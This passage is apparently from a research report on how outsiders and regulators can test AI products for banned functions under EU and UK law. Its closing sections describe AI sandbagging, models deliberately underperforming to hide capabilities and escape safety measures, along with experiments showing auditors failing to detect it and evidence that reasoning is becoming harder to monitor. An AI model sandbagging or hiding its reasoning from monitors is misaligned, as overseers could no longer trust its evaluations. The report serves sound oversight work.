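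Panels raise another problem because one person's data often include other people's. A worker who shares a screenshot of a dashboard may reveal the whole team's mood scores. Using software to blur names on the volunteer's computer, before researchers receive anything, is safer than promising to delete the names later.

### Testing for intimate images in the EU

The hardest legal problems arise when the output itself is illegal. The EU's ban on intimate material covers deployers, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A journalist who tests a nudification site for work is probably a deployer, while a private person who uses it on a neighbour's photo may not be. National criminal law may still apply to the private user.

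Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on the purpose of the use. A tester could argue that the purpose was to check the site's safeguards, but an authority could reasonably treat producing the picture as the purpose, because the tester meant the site to produce it. Recital 12 of the European Union's amendment excludes accidental generation and use for lawful purposes, and a deliberate test does not clearly fit either exclusion.

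Recital 13 makes the tester's position look worse. It says that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) or evaluation of whether a system complies. But that protection depends on the "without right" defence in national law, and the ban on intimate images has no matching exception.

They may have thought it unnecessary because adults can consent. The ban applies only to images made without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". If a volunteer gives that consent, a test that stays within it doesn't produce banned material. Researchers can still ask the Commission to confirm this in its final guidelines.

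The choice of photo therefore largely determines the tester's legal risk.

| Photo used | Legal position under the EU ban | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated adult | Outside the intimate-image ban if nobody is identifiable | Leaves open whether the site would treat a real person differently |
| Reporter's own photo, uploaded by that reporter | The person shown consents | Shows that the site undresses real people, but the operator can say the user consented |
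| Donated photo, uploaded by somebody else | Lawful if the consent covers what the site makes | Also tests whether the site checks the consent of the person shown |
| Photo of somebody who has not agreed | Probably banned, and possibly a crime | Adds little to a donated photo |

An AI-generated person has no recorded age, so if the face looks younger than 18, the output could count as child sexual abuse material even though the person doesn't exist. Testers should use figures who are unmistakably adults. A donated photo of an adult volunteer whose age is on record carries less of this risk.

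Reporters' own photos are quick to obtain, as the Reuters test of Grok showed. But when an editor asks junior staff for pictures of themselves, their consent may not be freely given. Staff need to be able to refuse without harming their careers.

Donated photos provide the best evidence but need the most careful paperwork. The consent form should list the products, the kind of output the testers expect, who may see the results, and when the testers will delete them. It should also cover unexpected output, such as the stripping videos that Grok Imagine made when asked for bikinis. A volunteer who agreed to one partly clothed picture has not agreed to an explicit video, so the testers should stop as soon as a product exceeds what the volunteer agreed to.

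Mantzarlis proposes a safe harbour for tests with donated images, which would protect testers who follow agreed rules. If the volunteers consent, its main value would probably lie outside the AI Act. It could stop a national prosecutor from treating the test as a sexual offence, settle data protection questions in advance, and give every tester the same photos, which would make results easier to compare. Recital 15 makes such protection more important because it says the new bans do not prevent prosecution under criminal law.

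### Child sexual abuse material and the UK's authorised testers

Consent or a donated photo cannot make a test for child sexual abuse material lawful. In the UK, using an invented child does not make it lawful either, because the law covers entirely synthetic images. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers and child protection groups therefore could not test models directly. Most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

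The UK has passed a law to change this. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers risked prosecution and that the government would let authorised people test under strict conditions. Breaking those conditions may become a crime. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson extended the plan to models that generate non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

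The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a power to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for testing. A memorandum to the UK Parliament says that ministers will create the defences by regulations, which both Houses must approve in draft. Passing the Act therefore did not by itself protect testers, who need regulations that are in force and an authorisation under them.

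AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations to test models, so few outsiders are likely to qualify. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child sexual abuse material online. A developer that tests its own model is not checking it from outside. The foundation could be independent of the companies whose models it tests, but strict secrecy rules might limit what it can publish.

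The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in the version of the Act published in August 2026. Staff of the communications regulator Ofcom and the security services have defences for their official work. Anyone else can try to prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A journalist might argue this, but only after being charged, and would need a separate defence for any images the tool produced.

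British law also restricts tests that use photos of adults. The Act refers to two existing offences of creating and requesting a "purported intimate image" of an adult without that person's consent. A tester who used a stranger's photo might therefore commit an offence by sending the request, even if the product refused it.

Moving the test abroad is not a reliable solution. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, points to a growing difference between American and British law on AI-generated abuse images. Members of a joint British and American team who share a file could therefore face different charges for it. American federal law prohibits images that can't be told apart from photographs of real children, and it gives private testers no general exemption either.

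Private investigators should therefore not test for this material. They can study a company's published safeguards, its response to earlier reports and its advertising for the product. If they come across such an image by accident, they should stop and report its location to the police or a recognised hotline. They should not save the output as they normally would, because a screenshot may be a further offence.

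### Safe harbours offered by AI companies

Many technology companies promise not to sue people who look for security weaknesses and report them responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this to research on harmful AI behaviour. It asks companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop abusers from claiming the same protection, universities or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could offer a fair appeal after a ban.

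Some companies already offered researchers partial protection by then. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the limits remained unclear. Cohere allowed customers to stress-test its API if they disclosed weaknesses appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. Other companies protected only traditional security research, and some kept the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Companies often revise these policies, so testers should save a dated copy before they start.

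*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected provider, since a flaw in one model often appears in others. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing of their systems as authorised.

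Companies have reasons to keep some limits. They can't easily tell a researcher who requests dangerous material from a criminal who wants it, and the output can do harm in either case. Thousands of automated requests cost money, and a competitor could use them to copy a model. Volunteers may also give researchers their friends' private messages. These are good reasons for rate limits, identity checks and data-handling rules, but much weaker reasons for banning a researcher who has followed such rules or for forbidding publication altogether.

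Even a generous safe harbour does not fully suit this kind of investigation. Most disclosure programmes ask researchers to tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing. That works well for a security hole, which the company usually wants to close. But a company that has quietly kept a banned function could use the time to hide it. The investigator should therefore finish the tests and store copies of the results with somebody independent before contacting the company.

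## What regulators may do from outside

A regulator has the legal power to test a product covertly and then order the company to hand over documents, whereas a journalist who runs the same test can only ask for an explanation. In the EU, most of these powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, which governs how national authorities check products such as toys and electrical goods. Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, so a chatbot counts as a product, and its provider and deployers count as economic operators whom an authority can investigate.

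### The powers in the order of an investigation

Authorities prioritize investigations by risk and have to take complaints and media reports into account. They can also act on their own initiative, which matters for a function like emotion recognition because the people it scores may not know about it and so can't complain.

Article 14(4)(j) lets authorities "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them. An inspector can therefore pose as a call centre manager, open a trial account and reverse-engineer the app. Article 74(5), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, lets the authority do all this remotely. Outside researchers have no such clear permission to decompile an app to look for a hidden function.

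Only after that does the authority need to reveal itself, by demanding documents or arriving at the office.

| Step | What the authority may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the product | Acquire it under a cover identity, inspect it, reverse-engineer it | Proportionate; national law may require a court's approval |
| Demand information | Obtain technical documents and data, supply-chain details and the names of website owners | Relevant to compliance; access to embedded software only as far as necessary |
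| Inspect premises | Enter without warning and collect evidence | Proportionate; national law may require a court's approval |
| Examine development records | Get full access to documentation and training data, if appropriate through an API | High-risk systems only |
| Read the source code | Obtain it after a reasoned request | High-risk systems only; needed to check the high-risk requirements; tests and documents exhausted or insufficient |
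| Evaluate the underlying model | Test it through an API or other means (European Commission only) | General-purpose models only; information from the provider insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate |

The rule on source code is poorly suited to investigating prohibited capabilities because an authority can use it only to check the requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include the ban on emotion recognition at work. A vendor might argue that its product is a lawful, high-risk tool for scoring customers, which would make the rule more likely to apply. But the main high-risk provisions apply to such tools only from 2 December 2027, so an authority that demanded the code before then would probably face a legal challenge.

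If an authority suspects a breach of Article 5, its safer legal basis is the general power to demand documents, data and "embedded software". The EU wrote that phrase with physical products in mind, such as a washing machine with a chip inside. It is debatable whether the phrase covers a program that runs only on the vendor's servers.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a separate power to evaluate general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may then evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, or to check whether the provider meets its obligations if the information already requested isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.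 It must give its reasons and a deadline in the request.

An evaluation under Article 92 would mostly show what a model can do. Article 5 concerns systems that a company supplies or uses, so the Commission would still need to show that the product delivers the banned function or lacks adequate safeguards. The evaluation could help show that safeguards are inadequate, for instance by finding that only a filter in the app prevents the model from producing intimate images.

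### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also added the newest bans, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many of the best-known products. The office now supervises AI systems built by the same company or corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. There are some exceptions, such as systems that police forces provide.

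| Invented case | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose maker also trained the model | AI Office |
| An image generator inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A call-centre product that a software firm built on another company's model | National authority |
| An employer that uses the first chatbot to score its staff's voices | AI Office for the chatbot's maker, national authority for the employer |

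This division could slow a case that depends on both the provider and the employer. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request with the provider's name, the facts, the provisions the provider may have broken and the grounds for suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act. The provider could change its product many times in that period, so the national authority should save its evidence before sending the request.

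The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority and can use them before it opens a formal investigation. It has to notify the company when it opens one, but before then it can make undercover purchases while the company still treats it as an ordinary customer.

The amendment also lets the office order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it, whether or not the system is high-risk. This partly makes up for the narrow rule on source code. The minimum list of national powers includes no equally broad power.

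### What counts as a sample of an online service

An inspector who subscribes to an AI service gets only temporary access to software on somebody else's computer, and so can't store the product and test it again a year later, as they could with a phone charger. The prohibited function may be gone by the time the authority writes to the company.

Neither regulation defines "sample" in a way that settles whether an account or a subscription counts as one, but the permission to acquire samples remotely suggests that it can. In practice, the authority can keep a full record of the session, including the network traffic and a video of the screen. If there is an app to download, the authority can also keep the installation file, which is the nearest equivalent to a stored physical sample.

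Such a record shows only what the service did during that session. If the company later argues that the service got the word "angry" from the transcript and not from the voice, an inspector who recorded only one version of the test sentence can't go back and try another. Inspectors therefore have to run the controls in the original session. A second inspector should repeat the test from another account, preferably on a different day, so that the company can't easily dismiss the result as a temporary fault.

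To stop evidence from disappearing, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could cover usage logs, configuration files and records of software changes. It is less certain whether a copy of the model counts as "data", so the order should name it explicitly. The order will also alert the company, so the office should send it immediately after the covert tests.

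Switching the function off doesn't undo an earlier breach. The AI Office can impose a fine for a continuing infringement up to five years after the day the infringement ends. Deleting the function quickly therefore helps the company less than it might expect, provided that somebody recorded the function while it still worked.

Location can also cause disputes, since many services run from outside the EU. Under Article 6 of the market surveillance regulation, an online offer counts as available on the EU market if the seller directs its activities to a member state. A site may not meet that test just because it loads in Germany. Prices in euros, pages in Italian or a completed sale to an inspector in Lyon would be stronger evidence.

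### The mystery shopping behind Temu's €200 million fine

The European Commission has already used mystery shopping in a large case, though it involved physical products and the Digital Services Act. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission reports that an independent testing organisation acting on its behalf bought products from the online marketplace Temu. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had small parts that could come off and choke a child.

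The Commission fined Temu for assessing the risk of illegal products badly, not for selling these products. Very large platforms have to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* explains. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal items. The Commission could compare that assessment with the results of the purchases.

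Besides the purchases, the Commission had Temu's replies to two formal requests for information, information from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. The authorities' data showed high rates of non-compliance in the same product categories, which partly made up for the fact that the selected chargers were not a random sample of everything on Temu. The press release doesn't give the number of items or the exact failure rates, so readers can't judge how large the problem was.

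The case took almost 19 months, from the opening of proceedings on 31 October 2024 to the fine on 28 May 2026. Temu then had until 28 August to submit a plan for fixing its risk assessments, and the timetable allowed two more months for an advisory board's opinion and the Commission's decision on the plan. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes a Temu spokesperson, who argued that the decision concerned the company's first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems".

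An AI company could make that argument even more easily, since its product may have changed several times during a case that long. The argument would be reasonable against an order to fix the product, but weak against a fine for what the product did earlier. Laboratories could re-examine the chargers throughout the Temu case, whereas an authority investigating an AI service would have to rely on its own recordings of the service.

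### Enforcement in December 2026

When the ban on intimate material took effect on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced action under the Digital Services Act, not an Article 5 case against a particular company. It sent formal requests for information to Meta, Apple (about its App Store) and Google (about its app store and search engine). The requests asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk that their services spread nudification apps, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading them.

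The Commission may be preparing to use the same approach as in the Temu case, which also centred on risk assessments and included two requests for information, though such a request is not an accusation. The Commission describes app stores as often the main way to reach nudification apps, but Offlimits found none in the Apple and Google stores in 2025. The difference may come from apps that advertise themselves as ordinary photo editors. Mystery shopping in the stores could show whether this is the reason, if the testers installed and tried the apps instead of only searching for the word "nudify".

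The companies' replies may be of limited use in a later case under the AI Act. According to Recital 32 of the European Union's amendment, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a reply showed that a platform's own image generator still made banned material, the AI Office would probably have to obtain that evidence again under the AI Act.

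The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no authority is investigating, because an authority that is buying samples under a cover identity has good reason to keep quiet about it. The record should become clearer over time, since national authorities have to report to the Commission every year on the use of prohibited practices and the measures they took, and the AI Office has to publish its decisions on fines and on binding commitments by companies.

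Who enforces the bans at national level is still partly unsettled. Countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, published by the European Commission, warns that the Commission may start legal proceedings against those that did not. Counts of how many complied differ widely.

| Source | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 17 June 2026 | Status clear in 9 countries, partly clear in 12, unclear in 6 |
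| CMS | Not stated | All countries notified their authorities, around 2,000 in total |
| 81 members of the European Parliament | Late November 2026 | Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework |

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, also counted the authorities that oversee certification bodies, so a country might have an authority for the bans and still not rank as "clear". *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, bases its figure on government notifications. A government can notify the Commission of an existing regulator before its parliament gives that regulator any powers over AI. Both counts could therefore be accurate, but the institute's is more useful to somebody who wants to know whether anyone will act on a complaint. In June the institute found that Austria had set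 up an AI advice desk but had not appointed a market surveillance authority.

Germany is further along. Köver reports that the Bundesnetzagentur has had the role since the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Under Article 11 of the European Union's market surveillance regulation, an authority can use evidence from another member state without further formalities. If one authority finds a product unlawful, the others must presume that it is unless their own investigation shows otherwise. A German test of a website could therefore help people in Croatia once Croatia has a working authority to receive the results.

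The Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems the AI Office supervises. Complaints about other systems, such as a small vendor's call-centre software, go to the national authority. People and organisations can also go to court themselves.

Complaints alone are unlikely to be enough for intimate images. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or otherwise associated them with such images. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22, a page with the member's biography or portrait linked to a nudification tool, which doesn't prove that anyone had made a picture.

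Shultz and colleagues argue that regulators should act on their own initiative instead of waiting for victims to find the images. The law already allows this, so the obstacles are more likely to be a shortage of staff and money and the difficulty of reaching small operators abroad. A list of pages that send visitors to nudification tools would be a good starting point for undercover tests.

### How often must a result recur to be "reproducible"?

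For general-purpose image generators, the new ban depends on whether the banned output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Article 5 and its recitals don't specify a number of attempts or a success rate. Suppose an authority tests a product with photos of consenting volunteers, without mentioning their consent, and gets an intimate image in 12 of 200 ordinary requests. The provider could point out that its safeguards blocked 94% of the requests.

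The authority could reasonably reply that if each request has a 6% chance of success, a user who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one image. A determined user with a free account could do that in an evening. The law also requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which is hard to reconcile with a 6% success rate. But Recital 12 accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the output and match the state of the art, so a provider whose competitors all fail 10% of the time would have a more serious defence.

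The authority's result would be much stronger if the 12 images came from many accounts over several days, and if a second team got a similar rate with the same instructions. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so researchers can still ask it to specify how many attempts, accounts and repeats it expects. Clear numbers in the final guidelines would make investigations more consistent.

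### The American route

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general also combine undercover work with compulsory demands. FTC staff have called funeral homes posing as customers to check whether they give prices as the law requires. The FTC can also issue a civil investigative demand, which is a written order for documents, answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Most state attorneys general can issue similar demands. New Mexico's case against Meta used both decoy accounts and internal company documents.

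The main difference between US and EU investigations is what the investigator has to prove. No general US federal law bans emotion recognition at work, so the FTC would usually need to show that a company had acted unfairly or deceived people. A vendor that kept such a function and said nothing might not have deceived anyone, so the FTC could much more easily pursue one that announced the function's removal but kept selling it. Under the EU's ban, supplying the function is a breach whether or not the vendor ever made a promise about it.

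### From an outside finding to a demand for inside evidence

An outside finding gives the authority a reason to use its stronger powers. The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens a formal investigation. If national law requires a judge's permission to inspect premises, the judge can ask why the Office suspects the company and how serious the breach would be. A dated recording of the banned function is much stronger evidence than an old brochure.

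The authority can also use the finding to decide what to ask for. A demand for "all documents about emotions" would be easy to attack as disproportionate and could produce a huge number of irrelevant pages. Inspectors who have tested call-centre software under a cover identity, for example, can ask much narrower questions.

| What the outside test found | What the authority demands | What the answer could settle |
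|---|---|---|
| A trial account for an Irish employer scored an agent's voice as "angry" | The names of EU customers with the setting switched on, and their contracts | Whether real employers received the function |
| The manual still lists a field called "agentMood" | Records of every change to the code behind it since January 2025 | Whether the vendor removed the function or renamed it |
| Unannounced test accounts got the function and announced ones did not | The rules by which the vendor identifies testers | Whether the vendor hid the function from them |
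| The score disappeared two days after a newspaper's inquiry | Internal messages about the change | What the vendor knew, and since when |

The customer list may be the most valuable of these. With it, the authority can go to an employer, which is also an economic operator, and look at the dashboard that no mystery shopper could buy. It can also ask the employer for past scores.

A company can be fined for giving a regulator a false answer, a risk it doesn't take with a reporter. When Hikvision wrote to its business partners that it offered no ethnic recognition, it faced no particular penalty if the letter was wrong. The AI Office can start with a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, but the office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the office makes a formal decision instead, the company must answer, and the office can also fine it for an incomplete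 answer. Each day of delay can cost the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

Authorities may use any information as evidence in their investigations, whatever its format, including a newsroom's recording or a volunteer's screenshot. How much weight the evidence carries depends on how well it is documented. Before an authority takes a measure, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, and its lawyers will look for faked files, mislabelled accounts and unreported tests.

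Outside investigators who want an authority to use their work should hand over the complete log, including failed attempts and positive controls, and not only the striking examples. They should compute a hash of each file on the day they create it and deposit the hash with someone independent. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so if anyone alters the file, its new hash won't match the deposited one. The tester should be willing to sign a statement about who ran the test and how. The submission should also identify the company behind the brand name and cover the legal elements, such as whether the person whose voice the software scored was an employee.

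A newsroom may have good reasons to withhold some of its evidence, especially if a worker leaked a screenshot. Exact instructions for repeating the test are then more useful to the authority than the screenshot. Its inspectors can open their own account, reproduce the result and base any demand on what they saw themselves, without knowing who the worker is.

Regulators can use the same tests after a case ends, for example by posing as customers to check whether a company has removed a function as promised. National authorities must have procedures for checking that a company has made the corrections they required. The AI Office can close a case by making a company's promises binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

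## How well the methods work on frontier models

Developers of frontier models sometimes deliberately leave a dangerous ability in a model and control who can use it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

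This gating is lawful, and Anthropic announced it. A tester who asks Fable for something its cyber safeguards block learns that a safeguard stopped the request, but not whether the ability is gone. In this case the ability clearly remains, because approved customers can use it through Mythos. If the gating had been unlawful and Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, the tester would have received the same refusals and could not have told from them that the ability remained.

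When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A tester could therefore mistake a mediocre answer from Opus 4.8 for the limit of Fable 5's ability.

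When Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, some users were wrongly convinced that it had become less intelligent. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside benchmark testers needed a day to show that the model was the same, but a classifier (a program that sorts requests) was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't inspect the model's weights, so the testers probably relied partly on Anthropic's June description of the arrangement. An unannounced one would have been harder to recognise.

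Testers learn much more when they can test both forms, because they can measure the gap between them, which they could not do with Fable alone. Anthropic published the two forms' scores side by side for version 5.1, and paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

A tester who wants to know who can reach a gated capability has to check the products built on the model as well as the model itself. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted customers, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that the model's capabilities also powered Claude Security, a product available to every company on the Claude Enterprise plan. Claude Security may offer only a narrow part of what the model can do.

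### Which methods suit which bans

How well the outside methods work depends on what the law or pledge forbids. The table compares four kinds of ban. The first three cover ordinary consumer functions (such as undressing people in uploaded photos), functions sold only to vetted customers (such as an emotion score for large employers), and dangerous abilities behind safeguards (such as knowledge that helps somebody make a biological weapon). The last column covers models that a company runs only for its own staff or research.

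| Method | Ordinary consumer function | Sold only to vetted customers | Dangerous ability behind safeguards | Used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Fair: sellers advertise it, but pages may be out of date | Fair: buyers need manuals, though few are public | Good where the company publishes its own safety tests | Weak: job advertisements, leaks and whatever the company reports |
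| Mystery shopping | Good: anyone can buy the product | Weak: vetting keeps out invented customers | Weak: a refusal reveals only the safeguard | Useless: nothing is for sale |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Good: they show which users get the function | Weak: a false application may also add legal risk | Weak: they show only whether safeguards vary between accounts | Useless: outsiders can't open accounts |
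| Volunteer panels | Good if enough customers have the function | Fair: a real customer can report it, if the contract allows | Weak: few volunteers ask for such things, and researchers shouldn't encourage them to | Weak: an employee can be a source, but hardly a panel |
| Probing the API | Good: many requests at little cost | Weak without an approved account | Fair: it measures how often the safeguard fails | Useless unless the public API uses the same model |

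A company's published assessment can be better evidence of a dangerous ability than anything an outsider could safely get by questioning the product. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable's safeguards exist to block such help, so even a thousand refusals from Fable would be consistent with that judgement. But the assessment depends on the company's honesty and on what it chose to test.

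As safeguards improve, outsiders also need to work harder to find a failure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its specialists needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A newsroom that spends an afternoon making ordinary requests may therefore find no failure, even if a specialist team could bypass the model's safeguards within hours.

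A weaker search may be enough for legal purposes, since plain requests are a fair test of compliance with the EU's ban on intimate material. A pledge to remove an ability from the model altogether is much harder to check.

### Faces and emotions in general-purpose chatbots

Chatbots that read images are a good test case because they may recognise a person or infer an emotion without a separate feature for it. The maker of a general-purpose model therefore can't remove such a capability by deleting a feature, as a vendor of call-centre software can with its emotion reader.

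OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that the company had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in photos more than 98% of the time, which brought the model's accuracy on such requests down to 0%. That figure describes only the answers users received, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero whether or not it could have recognised the face.

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 26 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, including recognition. It found considerable room for improvement even in the commercial models. Unless the researchers count refusals separately from wrong answers, a low score on such a benchmark could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it refused to.

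The evidence on emotions is clearer. *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions* (Nelson, Winbush and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a standard set of photos of actors posing expressions. GPT-4o and Gemini matched or exceeded human performance, although the models often misread fear. The EU's ban covers this kind of answer at work and in education, because the models named emotions and not just visible features such as a smile. All three models have since been replaced, and posed photos are easier to classify than webcam pictures of employees.

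Nelson and colleagues asked the models to name the emotion, so their study shows the models' ability and willingness to name it. It doesn't test whether a chatbot would still do so after being told not to. That would take at least two versions of each request, one plain and one with standing instructions that forbid inferring emotions. A neutral question about the same photo, such as how many people it shows, would be a positive control.

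Even if the chatbot always obeyed the instruction not to infer emotions, this would show only that a deployer can switch emotion inference off. In products built on an API, the customer usually writes many of the standing instructions, so an employer who wants emotion inference could leave that one out. The Commission's guidelines expect the provider to build in a safeguard against such employers, and the chatbot's obedience would not show that the provider had done so.

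Tests of face identification also need a control that shows the face alone, because a chatbot can often work out who somebody is from a caption, a football shirt or a building in the background. Suppose a chatbot correctly names 70 of 100 well-known volunteers from complete photos, but only three from their faces alone. It then relied on other clues for most of the 70. The three still need checking, because the chatbot may have guessed famous names and happened to be right. If it refuses on all 100 faces, the testers again cannot tell whether it could have identified them.

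### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

In 2024, most outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and see outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, which lets them train the model further and look for abilities it doesn't show. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, documentation and the company's own test results. Their argument still holds, and the companies now accept much of it.

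A tester who gets a refusal knows that something was withheld. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is harder to detect. A sandbagging emotion reader might describe an angry face as neutral, and the tester would conclude that the model was bad at the task. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* explains that this worries AI safety researchers because the results of dangerous-capability tests determine which safety measures apply, so a model that underperforms could escape them.

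In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI tested how well auditors could detect hidden capabilities. A "red team" trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A "blue team" then tried to identify the sandbaggers by studying the models' answers, looking at their internal activity or training them further.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the honest models. Methods that relied only on answers failed when a sandbagger convincingly imitated a weaker model, and an outside investigator can use only these methods on a closed product. The experiment shows that careful testing of answers alone can fail, but five models are too few for a percentage detection rate to mean much, and the red team built its models to be hard to catch. An ordinary company that switched off an emotion reader has probably made less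 effort to avoid detection.

Further training worked better in one respect, because a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would accuse innocent developers. The same problem would arise with a prohibited capability such as emotion inference. If a model can do this after a few training examples, the company may have hidden the ability, or the model may have learned it from the examples. Auditors could check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the ability.

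*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of small random changes to a model's weights. Such changes normally make a model perform worse, but a sandbagging model sometimes performed better, because the changes disrupted the underperformance before they disrupted the ability. This method also requires access to the weights.

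One useful check for outsiders is whether the model scores worse than chance. Suppose a tester shows a chatbot 200 faces and offers four emotions for each, so guessing would get about 50 right. If the chatbot gets only ten right, the probability of scoring that low by guessing is less than one in a billion, so the model must be using some information about the right answers to avoid them. A score of 50 is inconclusive, because the model may be guessing or may be hiding its ability more skilfully.

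The reasoning that many models write before answering is becoming a less reliable guide. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, warned of this problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

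The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. This bears directly on outside tests, because it means a model can do a lot of work that never appears in its written reasoning.

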